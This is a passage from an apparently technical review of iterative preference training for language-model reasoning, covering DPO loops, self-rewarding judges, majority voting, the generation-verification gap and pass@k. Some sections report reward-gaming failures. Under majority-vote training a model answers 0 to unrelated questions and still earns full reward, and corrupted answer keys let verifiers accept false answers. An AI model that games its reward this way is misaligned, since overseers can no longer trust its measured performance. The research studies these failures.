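On Llama, two samples gave a better result than sixteen. With sixteen samples, the score fell from 21.5 after the first round to 20.7 after the fourth, while PACE's rose from 19.8 to 22.2. On the Qwen models, taking more samples did no harm, and on Qwen3-4B sixteen samples gave the highest score. The results therefore support the argument against large samples on one of the three models.

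PACE scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than plain DPO with two samples, a gap about the size of the variation between test runs. Its saving in computation is clearer, since on Llama it took a fifth of the processing time needed with sixteen samples and the same time as with two.

The Llama baseline may also understate what the model could do before training. In these tests, the model solved 29.0% of MATH-500 before training and 36.6% after PACE. Lanchantin and colleagues measured 47.4% for the same untrained model with a different prompt and sampling method. Much of the gain from every version may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected way.

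Changes to the repair step made a larger difference than the choice between PACE and plain DPO. When the model saw the correct answer but not the failed attempt during repair, the average score after training was 18.0, barely above the untrained model's. Removing the check on repaired solutions lowered the score from 22.2 to 21.0. SFT on the repaired solutions alone, without the failed ones, gave 11.0, well below the score before training. A loop that trains on repaired solutions therefore seems to depend heavily on contrasting them with failed ones.

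### Errors in the answer key

The PACE team also tested the effect of wrong reference answers. They replaced 20% of the reference answers with 0, a number that a model can easily produce by accident, and ran four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column gives the share of corrupted problems for which the model produced a final answer of 0, which the verifier accepted.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Corrupted answers matched |
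|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, N = 2 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 12.7 | 4.3% |
| DPO, N = 16 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19.1 | 28.1% |
| PACE | 18.3 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.4 | 4.9% |

PACE was the only method that improved in every round. As the team predicted, sixteen samples matched far more of the corrupted answers than two did. Yet the loop with two samples, which matched the fewest, ended up much worse, below the untrained model's 17.9, so the number of false winners alone can't explain the decline. The team attributes it to a shortage of training pairs, but this is doubtful because the corruption removed only 12% of that loop's pairs, and the same method reached 21.7 with clean labels.

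Using two samples gave the best score after one round and the worst after four, so testing label noise for only one round could lead to choosing the wrong method.

Accuracy also fell when Tu and colleagues reversed the winner and loser in some of the pairs used to train Qwen2.5-7B. All pairs start a round with equal weight, so reversed pairs cancel correct ones. If 20% of otherwise similar pairs are reversed, the average push towards right answers falls to 60% of its normal strength, and at 50% it falls to zero.

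A wrong answer key usually does less damage than a reversed pair. If no response matches the wrong answer, the verifier rejects every response and an ordinary loop skips the problem. A false pair arises only when some response matches the error, so an error that models can easily reproduce, such as an answer of 0 or a common arithmetic slip, is more dangerous than a random misprint.

### Settings that help

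Some practical advice on stability follows from proofs about the idealised loop, some comes from measurements on a few models, and some is only customary.

| Setting | Support |
|---|---|
| Keep some weight on a fixed reference | Proved to limit concentration in the idealised loop |
| Make smaller updates | Proved to help in the idealised loop; measured for the learning rate |
| Mix in older or outside responses | Proved to reduce oscillation; measured only together with other changes |
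| Refresh the samples at least every 100 steps | Measured on one instruct model |
| Raise the sampling temperature in later rounds | Measured once, with a gain of about two points |
| Partly reset the weights | Measured, with gains of one or two points |
| Remove problems with guessable or doubtful answers | Customary |
| Limit the length of responses | Customary |

Chen and colleagues mention Trust-Region DPO, which updates the reference during training to stabilise it. A recent reference restrains each new step but doesn't limit the total distance the model moves over many rounds. That distance may not matter in a loop of three or four rounds. For a much longer loop, the theory supports keeping part of the original reference, although the model then improves more slowly.

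Experiments also directly support smaller updates. DPO improved the Gemma model that used Python code to solve problems, but only when the learning rate was low enough. The maximum learning rate that works depends on other settings, such as the optimiser's.

There is no agreed setting for sampling temperature. DPO-VP raised it over successive rounds, while both PACE and Lanchantin et al. kept it at 1.0. A higher temperature doesn't change the preferences or the reference, so according to the theory it can't prevent collapse in the long run.

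### Resetting the weights and reusing old data

Another way to stay near the original model is to move the weights back towards it. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied primacy bias, in which overfitting to early data makes a model worse at learning from later data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 200 times on one small batch and then on the rest of the data, and its mathematics performance never recovered.

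LoRR makes three passes over each batch of problems. Before each pass, it averages some of the model's current weights with the original ones. It trains on a mix of pairs from the initial dataset and new pairs from the current model, with the initial pairs falling from most of the mix to about half. It also adds an SFT loss on the winning responses, with a weight that grows from pass to pass, and updates the reference model after each pass. The labels come from a reward model instead of a verifier.

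Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the reset while keeping the rest of the method, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Share of the current weights kept | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| 25% | 42.1 | 36.5 |
| 50% | 43.0 | 37.9 |
| 75% | 43.6 | 36.1 |
| 100% (no reset) | 41.7 | 36.1 |

A reset that kept half of the current weights scored 1.3 points higher on GSM8K and 1.8 points higher on MATH than no reset. These runs reset only the output projections, one type of layer in the network. Resetting every layer in the same way gave 37.8% on GSM8K, close to the untrained model's 37.7%, so a reset that is too broad can erase what the model has learned.

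Raising β in the DPO baseline is a simpler change than LoRR and accounts for some of LoRR's advantage. The baseline used β = 0.01, a tenth of the value in most reasoning loops, which tied the policy only weakly to its reference. Raising β to 0.1 increased the Llama model's average on six benchmarks from 26.1 to 27.2, about half of the improvement to 28.4 that LoRR achieved. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same change raised the average from 37.1 to 39.4. A larger β is probably worth trying before resets.

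The experiments also provide some direct evidence that repetition can hurt. Three rounds of ordinary DPO with new responses each time lowered the average score of Phi-3-mini, a small instruct model from Microsoft, from 23.4 to 22.2. With LoRR, the average rose slightly, to 23.7. In the Llama model, the share of dormant neurons (units whose output hardly varies from token to token) rose from 7% to 59% over 200 steps of ordinary DPO, but only to 17% with LoRR. In Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary DPO raised the share from 15% to 26% over the same number of steps, so the severity of the problem depends on the model.

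On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, LoRR raised the average score on five benchmarks from 34.4 to 42.1, then 46.2, then 47.8 over three rounds. Liu and colleagues measured 46.9 for DPO-VP in the same tests. LoRR's 0.9-point lead is too small on benchmarks of this size to show that resets improved the loop, and three rounds are too few to show that resets would keep a longer loop stable.

Reusing older data is harder to assess because LoRR changes many other things at the same time. In separate tests, Liu and colleagues varied the proportion of new responses and found no ratio that suited every model. The Llama model benefited from its own new responses, while Phi-3 depended more on the existing solutions. Liu and colleagues therefore chose a changing mixture, but they did not show that it beats the best fixed mixture for each model.

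### Choosing problems and limiting length

Choosing problems carefully can prevent some false positives before training starts. For this reason, Lanchantin and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick an option without useful reasoning, and synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong. These are sensible precautions against the errors in the PACE experiments, although the team did not test how much each one helps.

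Length limits are equally common and just as little tested. DPO-VP limited responses to 2,000 tokens, and PACE limited them to 4,000 to save resources. A limit cuts off rambling responses that never reach an answer, so the verifier rejects them. But it also cuts off solutions that would have been correct with more space, which could teach a model to avoid long reasoning on hard problems. When a reward model supplies the scores, length can also distort the choice of which saved version of the model to keep. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores for length when making this choice in their chat experiments.

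## Can the model judge its own answers?

An answer key limits a preference loop to problems that someone has already solved. If the model could label its own responses, the loop could use any problem, including ones with no known answer. Self-made labels can work, but they usually improve a model less than true answers do, and they stop helping after a few rounds. Such a loop also can't correct a mistake that the model makes both when it answers and when it judges.

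The labels can come from the model's own scores, from agreement among several samples, or from a cycle of critique and revision.

### The model as judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first used SFT to train the base model Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging responses. Each judging example included a written justification and a score out of five. The researchers kept only judgements that ranked the responses in the same order as human raters had. Each round then had four steps.

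1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every response three times on relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and a program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless they tie, and the model trains on the pairs with DPO.

This worked well for chat. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% after SFT, 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. It also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human raters on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. But its responses more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have helped its win rate.

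Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 60.3% after SFT to 57.7% after the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because their prompts contained too little reasoning. The scoring criteria may also have contributed, since a wrong solution can be relevant, clear and complete.

The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Before the model was trained to judge, it agreed with human raters on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with another five-point scale.

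Later methods try to make the judge more reliable. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) scores responses with DPO's implicit reward and corrects for length, because a preference for long responses compounds as each round teaches the model to write longer candidates for the next. *CREAM* (2024) favours pairs of responses that different reward models rank in the same order. This can remove unstable judgements, but two versions of the same model may well make the same mistake. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge a mathematical solution step by step.

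### Agreement among samples

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used majority voting instead of asking the model to judge its answers. They assumed that a model's mistakes lead to different answers, while its correct solutions reach the same one.

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem, and a program counts how often each final answer occurs.
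2. A response with the most common answer becomes the winner, and one with the least common answer becomes the loser. In the first round, the program skips the problem if the top answer has less than half the votes.
3. The model trains with DPO plus an NLL term. The weight of each pair is the winner's share of the votes minus the loser's.

In the example about Natalia's clips, four responses end in 72, three in 24 and one in 144. A response ending in 72 therefore beats the one ending in 144, with a weight of 3/8. The three responses ending in 24, which leave out April, have no effect. If five of the eight had left out April, a response ending in 24 would have won.

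Prasad and colleagues started from the base model Llama-3-8B. A related instruct model wrote extra problems, which needed no answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved with greedy decoding after two rounds.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Preference pairs from a reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| SFT on majority answers | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| Preference pairs from voting | 63.9 | 19.7 |
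| Preference pairs from true answers | 64.3 | 20.3 |
| True answers, plus voting on extra problems | 66.6 | 20.5 |

Voting scored within a point of true answers on both benchmarks. The extra problems gave voting an advantage in the second round, but on GSM8K it was just as close in the first round, before those problems were added (61.0% against 61.4%). The method still used some labels, since the team tuned the settings and chose which saved version of the model to keep using about 800 problems with known answers from each dataset.

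A higher voting threshold gives better preference pairs but fewer of them. On MATH, raising the required share of votes from 10% to 50% cut the number of pairs from 6,700 to 1,800 but raised accuracy after one round from 15.4% to 17.4%. At 70%, only about 700 pairs remained and accuracy fell to 14.8%.

These runs also add to the evidence on base models outside the Qwen family. With true answers, two rounds of DPO plus NLL raised Llama-3.1-8B from 43.1% to 65.5% on GSM8K and from 15.7% to 22.9% on MATH, with no separate SFT stage. Tu and colleagues had barely improved the same base model with an SFT warm-up and one round of DPO, but they left out the NLL term. Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to answer in the required format.

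Agreement can also work where a reward model fails. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, voting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 11.6% to 18.1% over two rounds, while one round with the reward model left it at 11.3%. The puzzles were unlike the mathematics data used to train that reward model. Most of the improvement from voting came on easy puzzles, and the model still solved only 2.5% of the hard ones.

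### When the majority is wrong

Voting can't distinguish a common mistake from a correct answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer to a single problem drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Training on many problems at once is less fragile. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studied this with GRPO and found that, in a large batch, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Qwen3-4B-Base had the wrong majority answer on 76 of the problems in its first batch. The paper estimates that an update based on voting would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

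Unrelated labelling errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while correct labels push it in a common direction. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. Whether the errors have something in common therefore matters most. These measurements cover only single updates, and a full training run with true answers still finished ahead of one with voting.

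Training a model on rewards it produces itself tends to fail when the training runs longer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested several online methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself or being confident, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. This collapse did not occur with small training sets. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also reports that collapse gets worse as the training set grows, and attributes it to how training on one problem affects the model's answers to others.

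*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel. Because all its samples gave the same answer, 0, they received full reward.

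A preference loop has some protection because it stops training on a problem once every sample gives the same answer, which leaves none to reject. By then, however, the model may already be giving the same wrong answer every time.

### Critique followed by revision

A judge can also explain what is wrong with a response and have the model try again. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used this to create preference pairs in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*.

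1. The model writes a solution.
2. With a different prompt, the same model criticises the solution and marks it correct or incorrect.
3. If the mark is "incorrect", the model revises the solution with the critique in view. This can continue for up to four rounds.
4. When a revision finally passes, it becomes the winner, and the version just before it becomes the loser.

PACE repairs failed attempts in a similar way, but its prompt includes the correct answer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, also uses a model's feedback to refine responses. But Yuan and colleagues point out that it then trains a separate reward model, which stays fixed while the language model learns.

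Revision can also make a correct solution wrong. Qi and colleagues examined 100 Knights and Knaves solutions from Google's instruct model Gemma 3 4B. Revising each solution once corrected 27 of the 41 wrong ones but introduced errors into 12 of the 59 right ones, so the number correct rose from 59 to 74. For the 1-billion-parameter version, harmful changes were almost as common as helpful ones.

### The generation-verification gap

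Self-made labels help only if they favour correct responses. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the responses after filtering by the model's own scores − accuracy of all its responses

Suppose a model judges its eight responses to Natalia's problem, four of which are right. It accepts three right responses and one wrong one. Filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, so the gap is 25 percentage points. If the model had accepted two right and two wrong responses, the gap would be zero.

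If the next model learned to write responses exactly like the accepted ones, its accuracy would rise by the size of the gap. Imperfect training reduces the gain. If the gap is zero, the filtered responses are no better than the originals, so the model can learn nothing from them except perhaps a more consistent format.

Preference pairs depend on the gap in much the same way. Let a be the accuracy of the accepted responses and r that of the rejected ones. If the program pairs them at random, a correct response is preferred to a wrong one with probability a(1 − r), and a wrong one to a correct one with probability r(1 − a). The difference is a − r, which is positive exactly when the gap is positive. In the example, 9 of the 16 possible pairs have the correct response preferred, one has the wrong response preferred, and six contain two correct or two wrong responses.

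A strong model has fewer errors left to filter out, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap. For each problem, they divide the gap by the model's error rate, then average the results. The next table shows both measures on GSM8K for the Qwen-1.5 base models. Each model explained its judgement and gave a score from 1 to 10, and the filter kept high-scoring responses.

| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
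|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The smallest model could not improve itself this way. In larger models, the gap stayed between 1 and 2.5 points, while the relative gap grew fairly steadily. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. Instruct models did not reliably follow this pattern.

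The method of judging also affects the gap. When the 14-billion-parameter model chose between "Correct" and "Incorrect" without an explanation, filtering lowered its accuracy by as much as 5.6 points. The methods' mistakes only partly overlap, so requiring a response to pass several of them often helped. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the best single filter gave a gap of 4.7 points and three combined gave 5.5.

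Some tasks have almost no gap. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering added only 0.3 points, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Sudoku should have a larger gap, since checking a completed grid is easier than filling it in. On 4-by-4 puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. But the smaller Qwen-2 models had no useful gap, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for some models to check.

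### How repeated rounds close the gap

Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They mostly used SFT on the accepted responses, but also tried the Iterative RPO loss. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. On MATH, this took about four rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model gave verdicts without an explanation, the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

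This is expected if training works. After a round or two, the model mostly writes responses that its judge accepts, and the remaining mistakes are largely ones the judge can't detect. Song and colleagues also found that the number of problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in many attempts fell in later rounds. This happened with the 72-billion-parameter model as a fixed judge, but not when training used the true answers. A stronger judge can therefore still lead the model towards wrong answers that the judge accepts as right.

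A rise in accuracy does not prove that the judge was useful. After one round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than their own filtered responses had, and Song and colleagues traced this extra gain to better formatting of the final answer.

Voting also has a gap, the difference in accuracy between the majority answer and a single response. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that majority-vote training will stay useful as long as this gap is positive. In the Llama-3-8B experiments by Prasad and colleagues, the majority vote was 10.5 points more accurate than greedy decoding on GSM8K after the first round and 7.2 points after the second. The remaining gap left room for improvement, but a third round raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

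### Knights and Knaves without an answer key

Qi and colleagues compared labels the model made itself with true answers in a strictly closed loop, which starts with only a model and a set of unlabelled problems.

They trained Gemma 3 instruct models with DPO on Knights and Knaves puzzles with two or three people, then tested them on puzzles with two to eight. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. With the usual threshold of 60%, a solution could be a winner if at least ten of its verdicts were "correct", or a loser if at least ten were "incorrect". They discarded solutions with more evenly divided verdicts.

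The team chose instruct models because the judge has to follow instructions and return a clear verdict. Yuan and colleagues used SFT to teach their base model the same skill. But a base model can sometimes judge without SFT, as Song and colleagues' did when given four worked examples in the prompt, and voting doesn't require a judge.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, by the number of people in the puzzle.

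| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One self-judged round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Three self-judged rounds (best result) | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| One round with true answers | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One self-judged round, then one with true answers | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
| Two self-judged rounds, then one with true answers | 85.0 | 61.9 | 25.0 | 52.6 |

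One round in which the model judged its own answers gave 62% of the improvement from one round with true answers, and the improvement carried over to puzzles with more people than the model had trained on. Further self-judged rounds helped less. The best result after two rounds was 43.3%. The third round reached 44.1% with the best of four thresholds, but the other three gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, so the third round may have added nothing.

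A final round with true answers raised accuracy to about 53%. Qi and colleagues see this as evidence that self-judging leaves a persistent gap. However, they did not run two rounds with true answers on the same puzzles, so part of the increase over 46.6% may come from the extra round.

Another of their experiments makes a fairer comparison. It used puzzles with two or three people in the first round and four or five in the second. The table gives the best result for each combination of labels.

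| Labels in round 1 | Labels in round 2 | Accuracy, all puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judged | Self-judged | 44.8 |
| True answers | Self-judged | 48.0 |
| Self-judged | True answers | 53.3 |
| True answers | True answers | 53.3 |

Here, when the model judged its own answers in the first round, using true answers in the second added 8.5 points. Using true answers in both rounds did no better than using them only in the second.

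The 4-billion-parameter model was a poor judge at first. In a test on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. Surprisingly, labels from the original judge still raised accuracy by almost ten points. Perhaps its mistakes were mostly unrelated to one another and cancelled out, as in the voting experiments by Wilson and colleagues, but nobody has tested this for the judge.

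### Results for other models

The next table compares three sizes of Gemma 3 after one round, again as accuracy on all the puzzles.

| Parameters | Before | Self-judged (best threshold) | Self-revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The smallest model barely improved at its best threshold and got worse at the other three. Its judge accepted 16 of 50 right solutions and 15 of 50 wrong ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The model could still learn the task to some extent, since training with true answers raised its accuracy by almost five points.

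For the largest model, training with self-revision scored within 0.8 points of training with true answers, a difference no larger than the variation between test runs. Qi and colleagues describe this as 98.5% of the performance with true answers, but that figure includes what the model could do before training. Self-revision produced 87% of the improvement that true answers did. This comparison is the most favourable in the study and covers only one round.

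Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% with either self-judging or self-revision, but reached 30.6% with true answers. Its gain from self-made labels was about a sixth of its gain from true answers, a much smaller share than for the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

### Small gains on ordinary mathematics

Qi and colleagues also trained two models on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions with no answer a program could check. The table gives accuracy before and after one self-judged round. MATH-Hard contains the problems from the hardest level of MATH, and TabMWP has word problems with tables.

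| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | 75.8 → 77.4 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| MATH-Hard | 53.7 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 51.5 |
| TabMWP | 84.5 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 92.3 |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0 → 33.2 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

The largest gain was 2.9 points. Two further rounds raised Gemma's MATH-500 score only to 78.3%, and doubling the data to 40,000 preference pairs added little and lowered accuracy on two benchmarks. Qi and colleagues think the judge could not reliably recognise plausible but flawed reasoning on open-ended problems. That is likely, but they did not compare these results with a run that used true answers. These instruct models had also already been trained extensively, so they may have had less room to improve on mathematics than on logic puzzles.

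### What this means for oversight

When a model judges its own answer to be correct, that is weak evidence that it is, because the same misunderstanding can produce both the answer and the judgment. Repeating the judgment 16 times reduces random error but does not correct a consistent mistake. Agreement among sampled answers has the same weakness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that such agreement provides no independent guarantee of correctness.

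The loop's own measurements can also miss a failure. Qwen2.5-3B earned full reward for answering 0 to unrelated questions, so only a comparison with true answers would have exposed the problem. Anyone running such a loop needs some labelled problems that the model never trains on, even if training uses no labels.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model could judge the safety of its own responses and catch harder cases as its judgement improves. They did not test this, though their judge came to agree more with human raters, which gives the idea limited support. A response that is harmful in a way the model doesn't recognise would still pass.

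A separate judge may help if it can recognise errors that the generator misses. When Song and colleagues used different models to generate and judge, the generation-verification gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank with the generator's. The gap was not always positive when a smaller model checked a larger one. If this holds more widely, a fixed judge will become less effective as the model it checks improves.

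Even a modest number of true answers is valuable, though the evidence doesn't show how few would be enough. Prasad and colleagues used about 800 per dataset to tune their method and choose when to stop, but did not measure how much worse it would perform without them. In the Knights and Knaves experiments, the rounds that used true answers had them for the whole training set. Those results suggest saving a limited supply of true answers for the final round, but the team did not test a final round with only a few hundred.

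## Does training add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

When accuracy rises after a preference loop, the model may have learned to solve problems it previously could not, or it may already have solved them occasionally and now does so more often. Researchers call the second kind of improvement sharpening, because training concentrates probability on responses the model could already write.

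Most of the evidence from preference training suggests that it makes existing ability more reliable rather than adding new ability. This evidence is weaker than it looks because several of the tests had little chance of detecting new ability.

### What pass@k can and can't show

Suppose a model is tested on 100 problems. It solves each of 60 problems half the time and never solves the other 40. The table shows two ways its accuracy could rise from 30% to 48%.

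| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% |
| Solves the same 60 problems 80% of the time | 48% | 60% |
| Solves 96 problems half the time | 48% | 96% |

Pass@1 can be the same whether training adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable, but pass@32 rises only if the model solves new problems. If pass@1 rises while pass@k stays flat at large k, training has mostly made known solutions more reliable.

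The answer depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.3% chance of solving it within 32. If training raises its success rate to one in five, pass@32 for that problem rises to almost 100%, even though training has only made a rare solution common. In practice, "new ability" means solving problems that the starting model cannot solve in a feasible number of attempts.

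Lucky guesses inflate pass@k. On a question with four options, random guessing has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. AIME answers have 1,000 possible values, but random guessing would still have a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* found that taking more samples per problem raises the risk that the verifier accepts a bad solution.

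Easy benchmarks also hide new ability. If the starting model already solves 97% of the problems within eight attempts, pass@8 can rise by at most three percentage points.

### The result from reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem.

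To check for lucky guesses, the team read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with less than 5% accuracy. The base model had written at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found the same pattern in formal proofs, where a program checks every step and guessing doesn't help. GRPO clearly improved the results of a prover with about 7 billion parameters for up to 16 attempts per theorem, but the trained model did worse than the original at the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512.

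Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, none of which used a preference loss. Their result therefore doesn't automatically apply to DPO.

### Pass@k after preference training

Tu and colleagues measured pass@8 before and after one round of DPO on the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows results for the version that used high-scoring wrong answers as the rejected responses. Gaokao-2023-EN is a set of Chinese university entrance exam problems in English.

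| Benchmark | Greedy, before | Greedy, after | Pass@8, before | Pass@8, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.4 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| MATH-500 | 64.2 | 75.8 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| Gaokao-2023-EN | 55.6 | 63.9 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Minerva Math | 20.6 | 25.9 | 35.3 | 37.9 |

The MATH-500 results are consistent with training making existing ability more reliable. Greedy accuracy rose by 11.6 points, while pass@8 rose by only one point. After training, a single greedy response was about as accurate as the untrained model's majority vote over eight responses, which scored 74.6%.

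However, another of Tu and colleagues' results suggests that a flat pass@8 score on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Gaokao-2023-EN is weak evidence against new ability. When they fine-tuned the same base model on solutions by DeepSeek-V3, a far stronger model that could have taught it new methods, pass@8 didn't rise on any of these benchmarks either.

On Minerva Math, which had more room for improvement, DeepSeek-V3's solutions raised pass@8 from 35.3% to 51.4%. DPO raised it to 47.7% with pairs chosen by an outcome reward model, 41.2% with random right-wrong pairs, and less than 38% with either method that used a process reward model. Among the DPO pairs, those chosen by the outcome reward model gave the largest rise in pass@8 but the smallest in greedy accuracy, the opposite of what sharpening would produce. The model may have learned to solve more of these problems, or just to give more answers in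 a form that the checker accepts.

Qi and colleagues used a larger k and ran three rounds in which Gemma 3 4B judged its own answers.

| Rounds | Knights and Knaves, pass@1 | Knights and Knaves, pass@32 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 93.8 |
| 1 | 40.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 94.2 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 44.1 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 94.0 |

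Pass@1 on the puzzles rose by 13.1 points, while pass@32 rose by 0.8. Qi and colleagues conclude that the training mainly steered the model towards solutions it could already reach.

Much of the 78% on the puzzles could come from lucky guesses, both before and after training. A puzzle with two people has only four possible answers, and one with eight people has 256. The test set gives equal weight to each size from two to eight, so guessing every identity at random would score about 60% on pass@32. MATH-500 left little room for improvement, since only about 30 of its problems were unsolved at the start.

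Qi and colleagues also give no pass@32 figures for training with true answers. New ability is least likely when a model judges its own work, because it has no outside source of correction. The flat scores may therefore not carry over to training with true answers.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared DPO with SFT on logic problems that an automated solver can check. The 4-billion-parameter versions both solved 7,213 of the problems at least once. DPO solved another 25 that SFT missed, and SFT solved 8 that DPO missed. DPO's clearest advantage was that its model succeeded more consistently. But neither version solved the remaining problems, which numbered fewer than 20, so this test was close to its ceiling too.

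One early experiment had the opposite result. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that a DPO step on Flan-T5-Large, a small model that had just been through SFT, barely changed pass@1 but clearly raised pass@10. Cobbe and colleagues had found that SFT can narrow a model's range of solutions, so DPO may have restored some of the variety lost during SFT.

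The content of the responses also suggests that training made existing ability more reliable. Since DeepSeek trained R1, researchers have looked for an "aha moment", when a model begins to question its own work during training. Tu and colleagues saw no clear sign of one in DPO-VP. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already used phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate" before training, and DPO strengthened this tendency. Average response length also stayed fairly stable.

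### Self-improvement reversal

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) ran the broadest study of what repeated training does besides raising accuracy. They gave Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B a first round of SFT on the training set, then up to four more rounds of SFT on the model's own correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or the two in alternation.

All three methods raised pass@1, though the gains levelled off or reversed slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B went from 61.8% after the first round to a best score of 68.9% with SFT, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the mixture. DPO or the mixture did best when more than half of a model's sampled answers were correct after the first round, and repeated SFT did best otherwise. This fits the results from Llama models with low starting scores, which gained little from DPO alone.

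To see whether the models had learned to solve harder problems, the team took the test problems that Mistral-7B failed after the first round but solved after a later one, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them, so later rounds had mostly helped the model give an answer it could already find. Guessing alone could produce this result on the multiple-choice questions, but it is a less likely explanation for the programming tasks, where the answer has to pass tests.

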